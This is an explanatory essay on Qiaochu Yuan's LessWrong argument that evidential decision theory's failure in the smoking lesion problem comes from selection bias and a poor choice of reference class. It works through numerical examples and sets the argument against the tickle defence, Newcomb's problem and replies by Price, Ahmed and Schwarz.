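# Qiaochu Yuan's selection-bias defence of evidential decision theory

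## The smoking lesion and the case against evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your doing it. Its critics rely on a few puzzle cases in which the rule appears to give bad advice, and one of the best known is the smoking lesion problem. In July 2013 Qiaochu Yuan argued on the discussion site LessWrong that EDT seems to fail in this case only because it starts from a bad Bayesian update (a faulty revision of probabilities in the light of evidence), in which the agent making the choice treats itself as a random smoker. Yuan held that correcting the update should remove the bad advice without anyone having to give up EDT.

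### Two formulas for expected utility

An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. EDT and its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), both use expected utility, but they differ over which probabilities go into the average. CDT is the rule that you should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write both in one notation. Let A be an act, K a description of everything the act cannot influence, C a description of what it can influence, and u the utility of the result. Then:

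EDT: V(A) = Σ_K P(K | A) Σ_C P(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_C P(C | K, A) u(K, C, A)

The formulas differ only in the weight on K. EDT uses P(K | A), the probability of the fixed background given that you do A, so an act's value is higher if it indicates a good background. CDT uses P(K), which is the same for every act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory*, the letters V and U go back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who in 1978 distinguished an act's news value from its efficacy in attaining goals.

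For most decisions, the two formulas give the same advice. A student deciding whether to study for an exam knows that studying raises the chance of passing. Passing belongs to C, which both formulas treat alike, so both favour studying if the effort is small enough. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that EDT is attractive because philosophers understand conditional probability far better than causation, and a theory of choice that doesn't refer to causes avoids many difficulties. The formulas can disagree when an act is a sign of something in K.

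### The smoking lesion

The LessWrong wiki page *Smoking lesion* gives the usual statement of the problem. In an imaginary world, smoking correlates strongly with lung cancer, but only because a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Among people with the lesion, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same holds among people without it. You prefer to smoke, whether or not you are going to get cancer. You do not know whether you have the lesion, and you must decide whether to smoke.

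Contrary to what the case supposes, smoking does cause cancer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* relates that when the link became widely known in the 1950s, tobacco companies promoted the idea that a genetic disposition caused both. The dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists the puzzle as "Fisher's smoking gene problem", after the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had defended that hypothesis. Philosophers call such cases medical Newcomb problems. In them, a hidden condition causes both an act and a bad outcome, so the act is a sign of the outcome but not a cause of it.

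An example with numbers makes the clash visible. The figures are invented for illustration. Take 1,000 people, 200 of whom have the lesion. The lesion raises the chance of feeling a desire to smoke from 10% to 90%. People who feel the desire smoke 90% of the time, and everyone else smokes 10% of the time. Cancer strikes 50% of those with the lesion and 5% of the rest, whether they smoke or not. The expected numbers are these:

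| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Feel the desire | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Smoke | 164 | 144 | 308 |
| Smoke and get cancer | 82 | 7.2 | 89.2 |
| Abstain | 36 | 656 | 692 |
| Abstain and get cancer | 18 | 32.8 | 50.8 |

Among smokers the cancer rate is 89.2/308, or about 0.29. Among abstainers it is 50.8/692, or about 0.07. Now let smoking be worth 1 and let cancer cost 100. Naive EDT, Yuan's name for EDT that takes its conditional probabilities straight from everyone who has performed the act, gives:

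V(smoke) = 1 − 100 × 0.29 ≈ −28

V(abstain) = 0 − 100 × 0.07 ≈ −7

So the naive EDT agent abstains. For CDT, cancer belongs to K, because smoking has no influence on it. The right weight is therefore the rate in the whole population, 140 in 1,000, for both acts:

U(smoke) = 1 − 100 × 0.14 = −13

U(abstain) = 0 − 100 × 0.14 = −14

The CDT agent smokes, which scores higher than abstaining by exactly the value of smoking, whatever the cancer rate. A person who gets cancer scores −99 by smoking and −100 by abstaining, and without cancer the scores are 1 and 0.

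### The charge of managing the news

Most philosophers side with CDT here. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, reports that almost everyone regards abstaining as the wrong advice. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses the smoking lesion as its running example because the case is relatively uncontroversial.

In *Causal decision theory*, a paper that first appeared in 1981, David Lewis (1988) made the classic charge against EDT, that it commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". The naive EDT agent in the example gives up a pleasure worth 1 in return for a lower estimate of its own cancer risk, but the risk itself doesn't change. The gap between −28 and −7 means that the agent would accept a further loss of about 20 to be among the abstainers, with no effect on its health. Gallow, in *The Causal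 Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, likewise describes the complaint as one about acts that bring good news while making the world worse than the alternatives would.

A defender of EDT can reply that it is sensible to use P(K | A). To know how well off you would be after doing A, you should consider only the situations in which you do A, and P(K | A) is the probability of K in those situations. Isaacs and Levinstein, who think EDT is flawed, grant that it is far from clear which side is right at this level of abstraction. This is why much of the argument is about particular cases, and why a case with an agreed answer matters.

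### Newcomb's problem

The most famous case, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb, has no agreed answer. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already guessed your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed that you would take that box alone.

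If you think the predictor is 95% likely to be right and you value every dollar equally, EDT assigns an expected value of $950,000 to taking one box and $51,000 to taking both, so it favours one-boxing. CDT favours two-boxing because you can no longer affect what is in the boxes, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever they contain. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave rich. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see into the opaque box would always advise taking both.

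Newcomb's problem closely resembles the smoking lesion in structure. An earlier state of your brain causes both your choice and, through the predictor, the contents of the box, much as the lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Anyone who defends EDT in the medical case by letting the agent disregard its own act as evidence about the lesion must therefore say whether the agent may also disregard its act as evidence about the money. If so, the agent two-boxes, and little distinguishes EDT from CDT. If not, the defender must explain why the two cases differ.

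Isaacs and Levinstein argue that Newcomb's problem is also poor evidence for Lewis's charge. Functional decision theory, on which you ask what would happen if your decision procedure had a different output, also leads to one-boxing, but its formula has the same form as CDT's and gives no credit for good news. They offer a different case against EDT. Captors toss a coin in private and will torture John if it lands tails. In each of two rounds a light flashes red or green, with a 90% chance of red if the coin landed tails and a 90% chance of green if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is red too, after which the captors erase his memory of the round. He knows that he always decides the same way on seeing red. Paying cannot change how the coin landed. But if John is someone who pays, a red flash is weaker evidence of torture because it might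 come from the rigged second round, so his probability of torture falls from 0.9 to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. EDT therefore favours paying. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this result depends on a disputed view of how to update when you do not know which round you are in. The case matters for Yuan's defence because the misleading correlation does not come from a population of other people, so choosing a better population would not obviously remove it.

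### Screening off and reference classes

Yuan's argument uses two ideas from probability theory. One is screening off. X screens off A from B when, once you know X, learning A no longer changes the probability of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this with a barometer. Storms often follow a fall in the mercury, because a drop in air pressure causes both. If you already know that the pressure has dropped, a storm is just as likely even if the barometer is broken and doesn't move.

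In the table above, the lesion screens off smoking from cancer in the same way. Among people with the lesion, half get cancer whether they smoke (82 of 164) or abstain (18 of 36). Without the lesion, the rate is 5% in both groups. The puzzle arises only for an agent who doesn't know whether it has the lesion, because if it knew, smoking would give it no further evidence about cancer and EDT would favour smoking.

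A reference class is the group whose frequencies a person uses to set a probability for an individual case. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give the example of a life insurer that wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. The insurer gathers past customers of similar age, sex, weight and medical history and counts how many died within a year. If it insists on people identical to Alice in every respect, the group is empty. It can relax this requirement in many ways, and the resulting groups have different death rates. With finite data, there is generally no unique right choice of group.

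The 0.29 in the smoking example is a frequency of this kind, the cancer rate in a reference class of 308 smokers. An agent can use it to judge what to expect from smoking only if the agent's smoking resembles theirs in the relevant way.

### Two earlier defences on LessWrong

Yuan's post links two earlier attempts on the same site to rescue EDT from cases like this. In *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon’s Problem?*, AlexMennen (2011) considers a variant in which King Solomon wants to sleep with another man's wife. Charismatic leaders almost never do such things, but uncharismatic leaders often do, and they also often lose their thrones. Low charisma makes both adultery and revolt more likely, but adultery does not cause revolts. On the usual reading, EDT has Solomon refrain, because going ahead would be a sign that he lacks charisma.

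AlexMennen replied that this reading leaves out what Solomon knows about himself. Solomon can tell from facing the dilemma at all that he would sleep with the woman if nothing else stood in the way. He should therefore already conclude that he is probably uncharismatic, and holding back for fear of a revolt would not change that evidence. His final choice gives him no further evidence, so EDT permits him to do what he wants.

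Commenters recognised this as close to the tickle defence, an older argument that an agent who has noticed its own desire learns nothing more from acting on it. One of them compared it with Newcomb's problem, where an agent could look inward, work out whether it is the one-boxing type, infer what the box holds, and then take both boxes. AlexMennen answered that the prediction tracks the agent's final decision, so an inclination noticed along the way does not screen off the choice from the money. But a similar point counts against the original argument. A commenter suggested that charismatic leaders might also feel the temptation and eventually find a reason to resist it, in which case the final choice would be informative even after the agent has noticed the temptation. AlexMennen later retracted the argument.

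The second post, *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* (August 2012), begins with a farmer who hopes for rain. Rain is more probable given a wet lawn, and the lawn is certain to be wet if the sprinklers are on. According to the standard criticism, an EDT farmer would therefore turn on the sprinklers to bring rain. This inference is mistaken because P(O | E) > P(O) and P(E | A) > P(E) do not together imply P(O | A) > P(O). With a fair die, an even number raises the probability of a four from 1/6 to 1/3, and rolling a two guarantees an even number, but a two rules out a four. A farmer who knows from experience that sprinklers don't change the chance of rain has no evidential reason to run them.

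In the smoking case, O is escaping cancer, E is not smoking, and A is deciding not to smoke in order to escape cancer. Not smoking is generally good news because most non-smokers never felt the desire to smoke, as with 666 of the 692 abstainers in the 1,000-person example. But by the terms of the case, people who enjoy smoking and quit out of fear fare as badly as lifelong smokers. So P(O | A) = P(O), the decision is neutral news, and the EDT agent may smoke.

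This depends on the agent knowing its own motives. One commenter objected that people are bad at this, and that the more you want to smoke, the less likely you are to follow reasoning that ends in quitting. If so, even quitting for your health is some evidence that your desire to smoke is weak, which makes quitting partly good news again.

Yuan denied that the argument would also justify two-boxing. A reliable predictor anticipates your choice whatever your reasons for it, so one-boxing is still good news even when you do it for the money.

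## The argument from selection bias and reference classes

According to *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, what you can infer from an act depends on why you do it. Eleven months later, Yuan's post generalized this into the criticism that naive EDT suffers from selection bias, the error of treating a case as a random draw from a group when it got into the group some other way.

### The faulty update

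Yuan argues, roughly, that a naive EDT agent makes a bad update when it works out what would happen if it smoked by treating itself as a random draw from all smokers. Unlike with other smokers, the agent knows why it smokes in the imagined case, which is that it is working out what would happen if it did. That knowledge screens off the other possible causes of smoking, including the lesion. Yuan concludes that the bad advice comes from the update, not from the rule of choosing by conditional probabilities.

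Let R be the agent's knowledge of why it is considering the act. Yuan claims that P(lesion | smoke, R) = P(lesion | R). If R is also independent of the lesion, both equal P(lesion). In the 1,000-person example, P(lesion) is 20%, compared with 53% among the smokers. Using 20% for both acts makes smoking the better choice.

Yuan gave some everyday cases in which the naive update looks silly. In one, you aren't sure how rich you are, and you notice that people who throw away expensive things tend to be rich. Suppose that 5% of people are rich, and that 20% of the rich but only 1% of everyone else throw away a good watch in a given year (the figures are invented). Then about half of the people who throw away a good watch are rich. A naive EDT agent would conclude that throwing away its watch could raise its probability of being rich from 5% to about 50%, which seems worth losing a watch for.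 Yuan answered that you know why you are imagining throwing the watch away, and it isn't because you are rich. He had similar examples about skipping a shower, because people who don't shower tend to be clean already, and about playing video games, because people who play them tend to have no work waiting.

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Wolfgang Schwarz uses an example similar to the watch example. First Class passengers are rich and most Economy passengers are poorer, but nobody should buy a First Class ticket in order to be rich. Schwarz remarks that no existing decision theory recommends doing so. This partly supports Yuan, since it means that EDT, applied sensibly, already avoids the mistake. But travellers usually know how much money they have, and this knowledge would screen off the ticket from their wealth even without Yuan's argument. The harder cases are those where the agent lacks such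 knowledge.

The weakest step is the claim about screening off. An agent imagines smoking in order to compare its options, but it would actually smoke for some other reason, perhaps because it judged the pleasure worth the risk, and a lesion could have influenced that judgement. Yuan seems to have noticed the difficulty, since he added "or something like that" to his description of what the agent knows. Read literally, the step implies that the imagined act is independent of everything in the agent's past, and Yuan gives no argument for so strong a claim.

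The reasoning itself can also be evidence. One commenter proposed a lesion that lengthens life but leaves people unable to compute conditional probabilities. Anyone applying EDT can infer that they don't have it, so P(lesion | R) is zero even if the lesion is common. An agent therefore can't simply go back to the rate in the whole population. It has to ask what its own deliberation shows before asking whether the act adds any evidence.

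### Agents like you

Yuan also described the error in terms of reference classes, and this version is easier to defend. An agent that performs an act shouldn't compare itself with everyone who has performed it. He wrote that the appropriate class is something like "other sufficiently similar agents" who acted in "sufficiently similar circumstances". He admitted that he didn't know exactly what the class was.

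The argument allows the imagined act to have causes. It requires only that the causes that affect the population also affect the agent. If most smokers light up without thinking, and the lesion works by making people do that, their cancer rate is a poor guide for someone who deliberates first.

"Sufficiently similar" does little to settle who belongs in the reference class, as with the life insurer. A commenter suggested that people could have learned that the lesion causes both smoking and cancer only from experiments, probably randomised trials, and that the participants in those trials would then be the right class. In such a trial, chance decides who smokes, so the lesion is about equally common among those who smoke and those who don't, and the agent gets the 20% figure it needs. This works well where someone has run a trial. It is less clear why a person who is choosing freely should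 count as similar to a person who smokes because of a coin toss, unless we have already decided that the agent's own choice is no evidence about the lesion.

Another commenter thought it best to avoid reference classes entirely and to write out the agent's reasoning as an algorithm applied to toy problems. This makes it harder to slip in information that the agent doesn't have. But someone still has to supply the probabilities, and Yuan was asking whether those probabilities fit the agent.

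### If everyone followed EDT

Yuan also makes an argument about a whole population, which he thought he had found in an old write-up by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. If everyone in the world of the smoking lesion were a naive EDT agent who didn't know whether they had the lesion, they would all take smoking to be bad news, and none of them would smoke. There would then be no smokers to produce the correlation between smoking and the lesion. Any smokers must therefore either follow some other rule or know whether they have the lesion, and in both cases they are the wrong people for a naive EDT agent to compare itself with.

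Yuan added that if these agents compared themselves only with each other, smoking would no longer give them any information about the lesion. The advice not to smoke therefore rests on a correlation that disappears once everyone takes the advice, which he called a reflective inconsistency.

The last step doesn't follow. P(lesion | smoke) is P(lesion and smoke) divided by P(smoke). If nobody like you smokes, both numbers are zero, so the ratio is undefined, not 20%. *Evidential and Causal Decision* accordingly states Richard Jeffrey's standard evidential formula only for propositions to which the agent gives a probability above zero. So the population argument shows that the frequencies among EDT agents can't support the advice to abstain, but not that they support smoking.

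LessWrong commenters argued over whether this is a problem for EDT itself. One described EDT as a procedure in which you assume that you saw yourself doing X, update on that, and calculate the utility. Another objected that an ideal Bayesian reasoner knows all logical facts, including what EDT recommends for any given input. If such a reasoner knows that it follows EDT and that EDT rejects X, it can't update on having done X, because it knows that this is impossible. The definition also looks circular, since the update depends on EDT's recommendation, which itself depends on the update.

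The first commenter replied that the assumption is only "I saw myself doing X", which doesn't mention EDT, and asked whether knowing all logical facts prevents anyone from imagining a world in which they act differently. The objector answered that if an agent knows it follows EDT, seeing itself do X implies that EDT recommended X. The agent can still imagine acting differently, but imagining a different world differs from updating on evidence, and EDT is supposed to need only updating. It seems right that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own choice has no use for P(lesion | smoke).

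An agent that is still deliberating may give smoking a nonzero probability. The ratio is then defined, but its value depends on how the agent thinks it might come to smoke.

James Lucassen later posted a version of the same puzzle. He asked how an EDT agent can learn anything from the fact that smokers tend to have the lesion, if everyone in the country follows EDT and so nobody smokes. Lucassen concluded that "EDT agents who smoke" is a contradiction in terms, and that the comparison has to be between whole decision theories, some of which lead to smoking. A reply to the post offered a different model, in which the lesion has a small probability of taking over your mind and making you smoke, and you can't tell whether it has.

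Such details can change whether Yuan's conclusion follows. Suppose 1,000 EDT agents intend to abstain, and 200 of them have the lesion. If everyone has a 1% chance of slipping and smoking, we expect 2 people with the lesion and 8 without it to smoke. The lesion rate among smokers is then 20%, the same as in the population, so smoking is no longer bad news and Yuan's conclusion follows. But if only the lesion causes slips, and does so 5% of the time, we expect 10 smokers, all with the lesion. Smoking is then very bad news, and the advice to abstain survives even though everyone tries to follow it. A defender of Yuan can say that those 10 people didn't choose to smoke, so their lesion rate is no evidence about someone who does. That would be a fair reply if people could tell whether they were choosing to smoke or the lesion was making them, but the model rules this out.

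Another commenter posed a dilemma. If the lesion works by changing how people decide, then people who have it aren't using EDT, and there is little point in asking what EDT would recommend to them. If it works by changing what they want, then anyone who prefers to smoke already has the relevant evidence. *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a later post that also calls the original problem ill-posed, looks for a case that fits neither option. It describes agents made of two parts. One part holds the agent's picture of the world but has no access to the agent's utility function, and the other combines the picture with the utility function to choose an act. Such agents can all follow EDT and still want different things without knowing it, so they can learn something about themselves from their acts. The population argument therefore rules out only those smoking lesions in which all the agents want the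 same thing, reason in the same way and never make mistakes.

### The volcano and the cliff

A commenter called Jiro argued the point about choice using a more extreme lesion. Everyone who has it jumps into an active volcano and dies, and nobody else does. Jiro argued that asking whether you should jump makes no sense if the lesion also determines what you do, because asking what a decision theory recommends assumes that you can decide. Even a weaker correlation, in Jiro's view, conflicts with this assumption unless it holds only for people who don't use a decision theory.

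Another commenter found that last possibility quite realistic, since quick, intuitive choices and slow, deliberate ones may come from different processes in the brain. A defender of EDT drew a conclusion that fits Yuan's argument. If the people in Jiro's example follow the rule "jump if you have the lesion, otherwise don't", their record describes agents who follow that rule. Someone who uses that record as though it described an EDT agent is applying EDT with false probabilities, and shouldn't blame the theory for the result.

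The reply was that this argument proves too much. Suppose that everything we know about falling off cliffs comes from people who were drunk, none of whom was using EDT. If an EDT agent may ignore the smokers' cancer rate because the smokers decided differently, it should also be able to ignore the evidence that getting drunk near a cliff is dangerous. Drunkenness leads to falls and falls lead to death, whereas the lesion leads both to smoking and to cancer, yet the two cases can have the same pattern of probabilities. CDT can distinguish them because it takes account of the direction of causation. EDT uses only the probabilities, so if using EDT breaks the correlation in one case, it should break it in the other.

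This is a serious objection to any defence that discards data merely because they come from people who reasoned differently. A defender of similar agents can partly answer it, because in real life we know far more about falls. People have slipped, jumped and been pushed, both drunk and sober, and they died at similar rates from similar heights. A correlation that holds across so many different causes of falling will probably hold for a new cause too. This reasoning doesn't apply to smoking in the imaginary world, where the correlation would vanish among people who smoked because of a coin toss. But the answer requires varied data. If all the records come from drunk people, a sober person can't use "similar agents" to work out which of their misfortunes to expect.

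### Where the two versions part ways

Yuan's two versions lead to the same choice in the smoking lesion. They lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, although Yuan does not say so. The philosopher Huw Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, works through Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right about 99% of the time. Suppose the predictor is this accurate about agents who think about the problem as you do. If you compare yourself with them, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so you take one. Suppose instead that considering an act screens off all its other causes, including the earlier state of your brain that the predictor relied on. Your choice is then no evidence about the prediction, so you take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

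Yuan probably wouldn't have welcomed this, because elsewhere in the post he criticises a rival defence of EDT for recommending two-boxing. He could avoid it by saying that considering an act screens off a lesion but not a prediction, because the predictor anticipates the deliberation itself. But then his argument rests entirely on the claim about similar agents and no longer needs the claim about knowing why you are considering the act.

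Even the appeal to similar agents supports one-boxing only if "similar circumstances" is read a certain way. Schwarz compares two readings in a discussion of Arif Ahmed, who defends one-boxing. If two people are in the same situation whenever they have the same information, one-boxers do far better than two-boxers. Schwarz prefers to hold fixed everything relevant outside the agent's control, including what is in the opaque box. Two-boxers then come out $1,000 ahead, both among people who face a full box and among people who face an empty one. Schwarz concedes that he can't justify his grouping without assuming what he wants to prove, and argues that Ahmed can't either. If he is right, a reference class can't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT, because each side will choose the class that suits its theory.

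### Price's earlier argument

A commenter on Yuan's post wrote that Price had made roughly the same point in the 1986 paper "Against Causal Decision Theory". There is much truth in this. *Egan and Agents*, which discusses Price's defence at length, quotes the principle the 1986 paper relies on: "in making a probabilistic judgement, take into account all the relevant evidence available." An agent's evidence includes its own reasons for acting, so it should not treat itself as just anyone who performed the act.

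Price developed the idea in 1991 with a case about chocolate. A bodily state that precedes migraine makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a headache, but chocolate itself is harmless. Coco loves chocolate and fears migraine. People who don't eat chocolate seldom get migraines, but Price points out that most of them never felt like eating any. Coco would be abstaining only to avoid bad news, and this motive supplies "an alternative causal explanation" of his restraint, one unrelated to whether a migraine is coming. He would belong to the subclass of people who abstain for that reason, and he has no idea how often they get migraines. So he should set the correlation aside and decide based on the fact that he enjoys chocolate.

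This contains both of Yuan's ideas, the reason that displaces other causes and the narrower reference class. But Yuan uses them to correct what the agent infers from imagining that it smokes, while Price uses them to correct what Coco infers from imagining that he abstains. Price also moves from not knowing a probability to ignoring the correlation altogether, and this extra step is open to doubt. If Coco doesn't know how often people who abstain out of fear get migraines, it doesn't follow that they get them as often as people who eat chocolate. Eating chocolate may still be strong evidence of a coming migraine. The 2012 post's argument is stronger here because it took the two rates to be equal by the terms of the case.

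*Egan and Agents* raises a further problem, using a case by the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he very much doesn't want to die. Most people think he shouldn't press. Ordinary EDT agrees, because pressing would be strong evidence that he is a psychopath. Price's reasoning puts this verdict in doubt, because if Paul held back, he would be doing so to avoid that evidence, and so he too would have to set aside the correlation between pressing and being a psychopath.

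Yuan's claim about screening off has the same consequence. Suppose that killing all psychopaths is worth 20 to Paul if he survives, that dying is worth −100, and that he starts out 5% sure that he is a psychopath. If pressing the button gives him no evidence about whether he is one, pressing is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14, and he presses. If pressing would make him 90% sure that he is one, it is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 100 = −88, and he doesn't press. An agent that ignores what its acts reveal about it avoids the mistake in the smoking lesion case but may make one in cases like Paul's.

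By 2011, Price had a more definite test for which correlations to keep: whether the correlation would survive if a random process picked the act instead of the agent. Nobody expects people assigned by chance not to smoke to carry the gene less often, so an agent who treats not smoking as good news is making "a mistaken probabilistic inference, not a mistaken decision". Yuan's diagnosis is almost the same. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on how the predictor works. A seer who foresees even random choices will still have filled the box for one-boxers, so Price says you should take one box. A more realistic predictor, who studies people's psychology, would be bad at guessing random choices. The correlation then disappears and, by Price's test, you should take both boxes, even if the predictor has been right 99% of the time about people who deliberate as you do.

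Price lists his own 1986 paper as a version of the tickle defence, but Yuan regarded that defence as a patch for only part of a more general problem.

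## The tickle defence and Yuan's proposed repairs

The tickle defence relies on an assumption about how the lesion causes people to smoke. Presumably it gives them a desire to smoke, which they can usually notice. The tickle is this felt desire, or any other inner state that an agent can notice before choosing. Someone who feels the desire already has evidence that they have the lesion, so choosing to smoke gives them no further evidence of it.

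In the example of 1,000 people, 260 feel the desire and 180 of those have the lesion, or about 69%. Of the 260, 234 smoke and 26 abstain. The smokers include 162 people with the lesion and the abstainers include 18, so the lesion rate is 69% in both groups and the cancer rate is 36% in both. For an EDT agent that has noticed the desire:

V(smoke) = 1 − 100 × 0.36 = −35

V(abstain) = 0 − 100 × 0.36 = −36

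This agent smokes. It expects a far worse outcome than the −7 the naive EDT agent expected from abstaining, but only because it now knows it is one of the 260.

### What the defence assumes

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the argument in 1982, and Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, puts it into formulas. Let C be the common cause, A the act, S the bad outcome and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells held that a common cause can influence a rational agent's act only through its beliefs and desires. Given T, then, the act is equally likely with or without the cause:

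P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not-C)

Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A, T) = P(C | T), and the act is no evidence about the cause given T. The act was evidence about the outcome only because it was evidence about the cause, so P(S | A, T) = P(S | T). An agent that knows T assigns S the same probability whatever it does, and EDT agrees with CDT.

Arif Ahmed defends a similar argument in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He assumes that the bad condition produces the act only through the agent's present beliefs and desires, and that the agent knows enough about these to learn nothing more from the act. Johannes Treutlein and Caspar Oesterheld noted in 2018 that a common cause might also change the agent's decision algorithm, which these assumptions leave out.

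Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to actual smoking. Noticing the desire wouldn't help here, because someone with the gene is more likely to end up smoking than someone without it who has the same desire and intention. Ahmed answered that the real options in such a case are trying to smoke and not trying. Trying is no evidence of the gene, so EDT recommends trying. Wolfgang Schwarz agrees in his discussion of Ahmed's chapter, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. Sylvester Kollin, a doctoral student at Stockholm University, cites Ahmed for the more general reply that if the lesion doesn't work through your beliefs and desires, smoking isn't a genuine option for you and the case is no argument against EDT.

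The general reply does not cover a lesion that inclines people towards CDT. Such a lesion would bypass their beliefs about smoking and their desire for it, yet they would still deliberate and choose. Eells and Ahmed both rejected this possibility. Eells thought that such a cause couldn't affect which decision rule a rational person uses. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would make people smoke even if they had never heard of the correlation with cancer. CDT and EDT recommend the same choice for those people, so a difference in decision rule couldn't explain why they smoke more.

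Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, answers both. He imagines a world in which everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless but a sign of cancer. Interviews reveal no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and non-smokers, so the lesion must be affecting how people decide. Against Eells, he points out that many people make mistakes about decision theory and persist in them for decades despite careful thought. In this world no informative tickle comes before the decision, so EDT apparently implies that one should abstain. Neal would smoke, but he grants that an advocate of EDT might not share this intuition. He also admits that the story is implausible, though not much more so than the usual one.

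### How well the agent must know itself

Schwarz is more worried about the assumption that agents know their own desires. An agent could reliably choose what EDT recommends, given its beliefs and desires, without knowing what they are.

In the example, the defence works only if people can tell almost without error whether they have the desire. Suppose they judge correctly 80% of the time, and their errors have nothing to do with the lesion. Of the 356 who think they have the desire, 202 smoke and 154 abstain. The lesion rate is 64% among the smokers and 12% among the abstainers, so EDT assigns a value of about −33 to smoking and −10 to abstaining. Even an error rate of 0.2% would leave the smokers' cancer risk 1.4 percentage points higher than the abstainers'. Because cancer is 100 times as bad as smoking is good in this example, EDT would still recommend abstaining.

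Ahmed suggests that deliberation can supply the missing knowledge, since you learn that you want to smoke as you find yourself deciding to. Schwarz replies in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that this information comes too late. If you are already certain that you will smoke, smoking is no longer news, but by then you have made up your mind and the expected utility of abstaining is undefined. If you are only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news.

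Ahmed has another argument that requires less self-knowledge. Suppose you know that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if you abstain, this will be your reason. Then abstaining shows only that you respond to bad news, which has no bearing on whether you have the gene. So smoking isn't worse news, which contradicts the assumption. This is close to Price's argument about Coco and the chocolate. Schwarz offers a case in which the assumption fails. The gene gives its carriers a desire to smoke so strong that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, and all of them smoke. You don't have the gene but don't know this, and you can't tell by introspection how strong your desire is. Abstaining would show that you lack the gene, so you should abstain according to EDT but smoke according to CDT. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent.

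Kollin finds Eells's and Ahmed's versions convincing even without full introspection, and cites Oesterheld's 2022 review. But knowing that a perfectly informed agent would smoke doesn't help an agent that can report its desires only roughly, as in the 80% example. That agent needs a reason to think that its own choice is uninformative given what it knows.

A commenter on Yuan's post proposed a less artificial test. *Toxoplasma gondii* is a parasite that many people carry and that reproduces in cats. Infected rats lose some of their fear of cats, and researchers have speculated that infected people become fonder of cats and more willing to take risks. In the version in *Evidential decision theory*, 20% of the people who choose to pet cats are infected. *Toxoplasmosis dilemma* gives the CDT answer, which is to pet the kitten. Another commenter noted that cats can also infect people in real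 life, and the puzzle has to set this causal link aside.

If the parasite only made people fond of cats, the tickle defence would work well, since fondness is easy to notice. Its effect on risk-taking is harder for the defence to handle. Suppose 1,000 people are equally fond of cats and 150 of them are infected, and that 80% of the infected but only 40% of the others dare to pet a strange cat (these figures are also invented). Then 120 of the 460 who pet it are infected, or 26%, compared with 30 of the 540 who don't, or 6%. Petting the cat is therefore still evidence of infection for someone who has noticed their fondness, unless they also know how bold they are and how bold they would have been without the parasite.

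### Why Yuan called it a patch

Yuan credited the tickle defence with making the agent ignore less information than naive EDT does. He still saw it as "a patch covering up part of a more general problem", that of choosing a reference class. Noticing a desire moves the agent from the class of all smokers to the class of people who share its desire. This helps when the lesion works through the desire, but it doesn't tell the agent which other facts to use to narrow the class. For example, the naive inference from throwing away a watch to being rich is just as bad, but nobody throws away a watch because of an urge that rich people feel.

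He also remarked that if everyone used EDT with tickles, the correlation between smoking and the lesion would disappear, so perhaps something is wrong with the problem itself. But the correlation would disappear only if everyone wanted to smoke. If the 260 people with the desire all smoked and the other 740 all abstained, 69% of smokers would have the lesion, compared with under 3% of abstainers. The correlation in the whole population would be stronger than before. It would be absent only among people with the same desire, which is enough for the tickle defence.

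His other complaint was about the defence's effect in Newcomb's problem. Eells argued that even when no sensation reveals the common cause, a sophisticated agent always has a metatickle, a proposition describing its own beliefs and desires (the T in the formulas above). If the common cause in Newcomb's problem works through beliefs and desires that the agent knows, then taking one box is no longer evidence that the million is there, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

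Yudkowsky discusses these defences in section 9 of *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), using chewing gum in place of smoking. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing is better in both groups, although it is a sign of the gene. A gene that evolved long before anyone studied the matter would presumably act through a craving for gum, so the tickle defence can recommend chewing. In the metatickle version, the agent keeps updating on its tentative decision until the decision stops changing. Yudkowsky objects that this leads EDT to recommend two-boxing, so it repairs EDT in medical cases but makes it lose in Newcomb's problem, as CDT does. Yuan wanted a theory that recommends both smoking and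 one-boxing, so the metatickle defence didn't meet his needs either.

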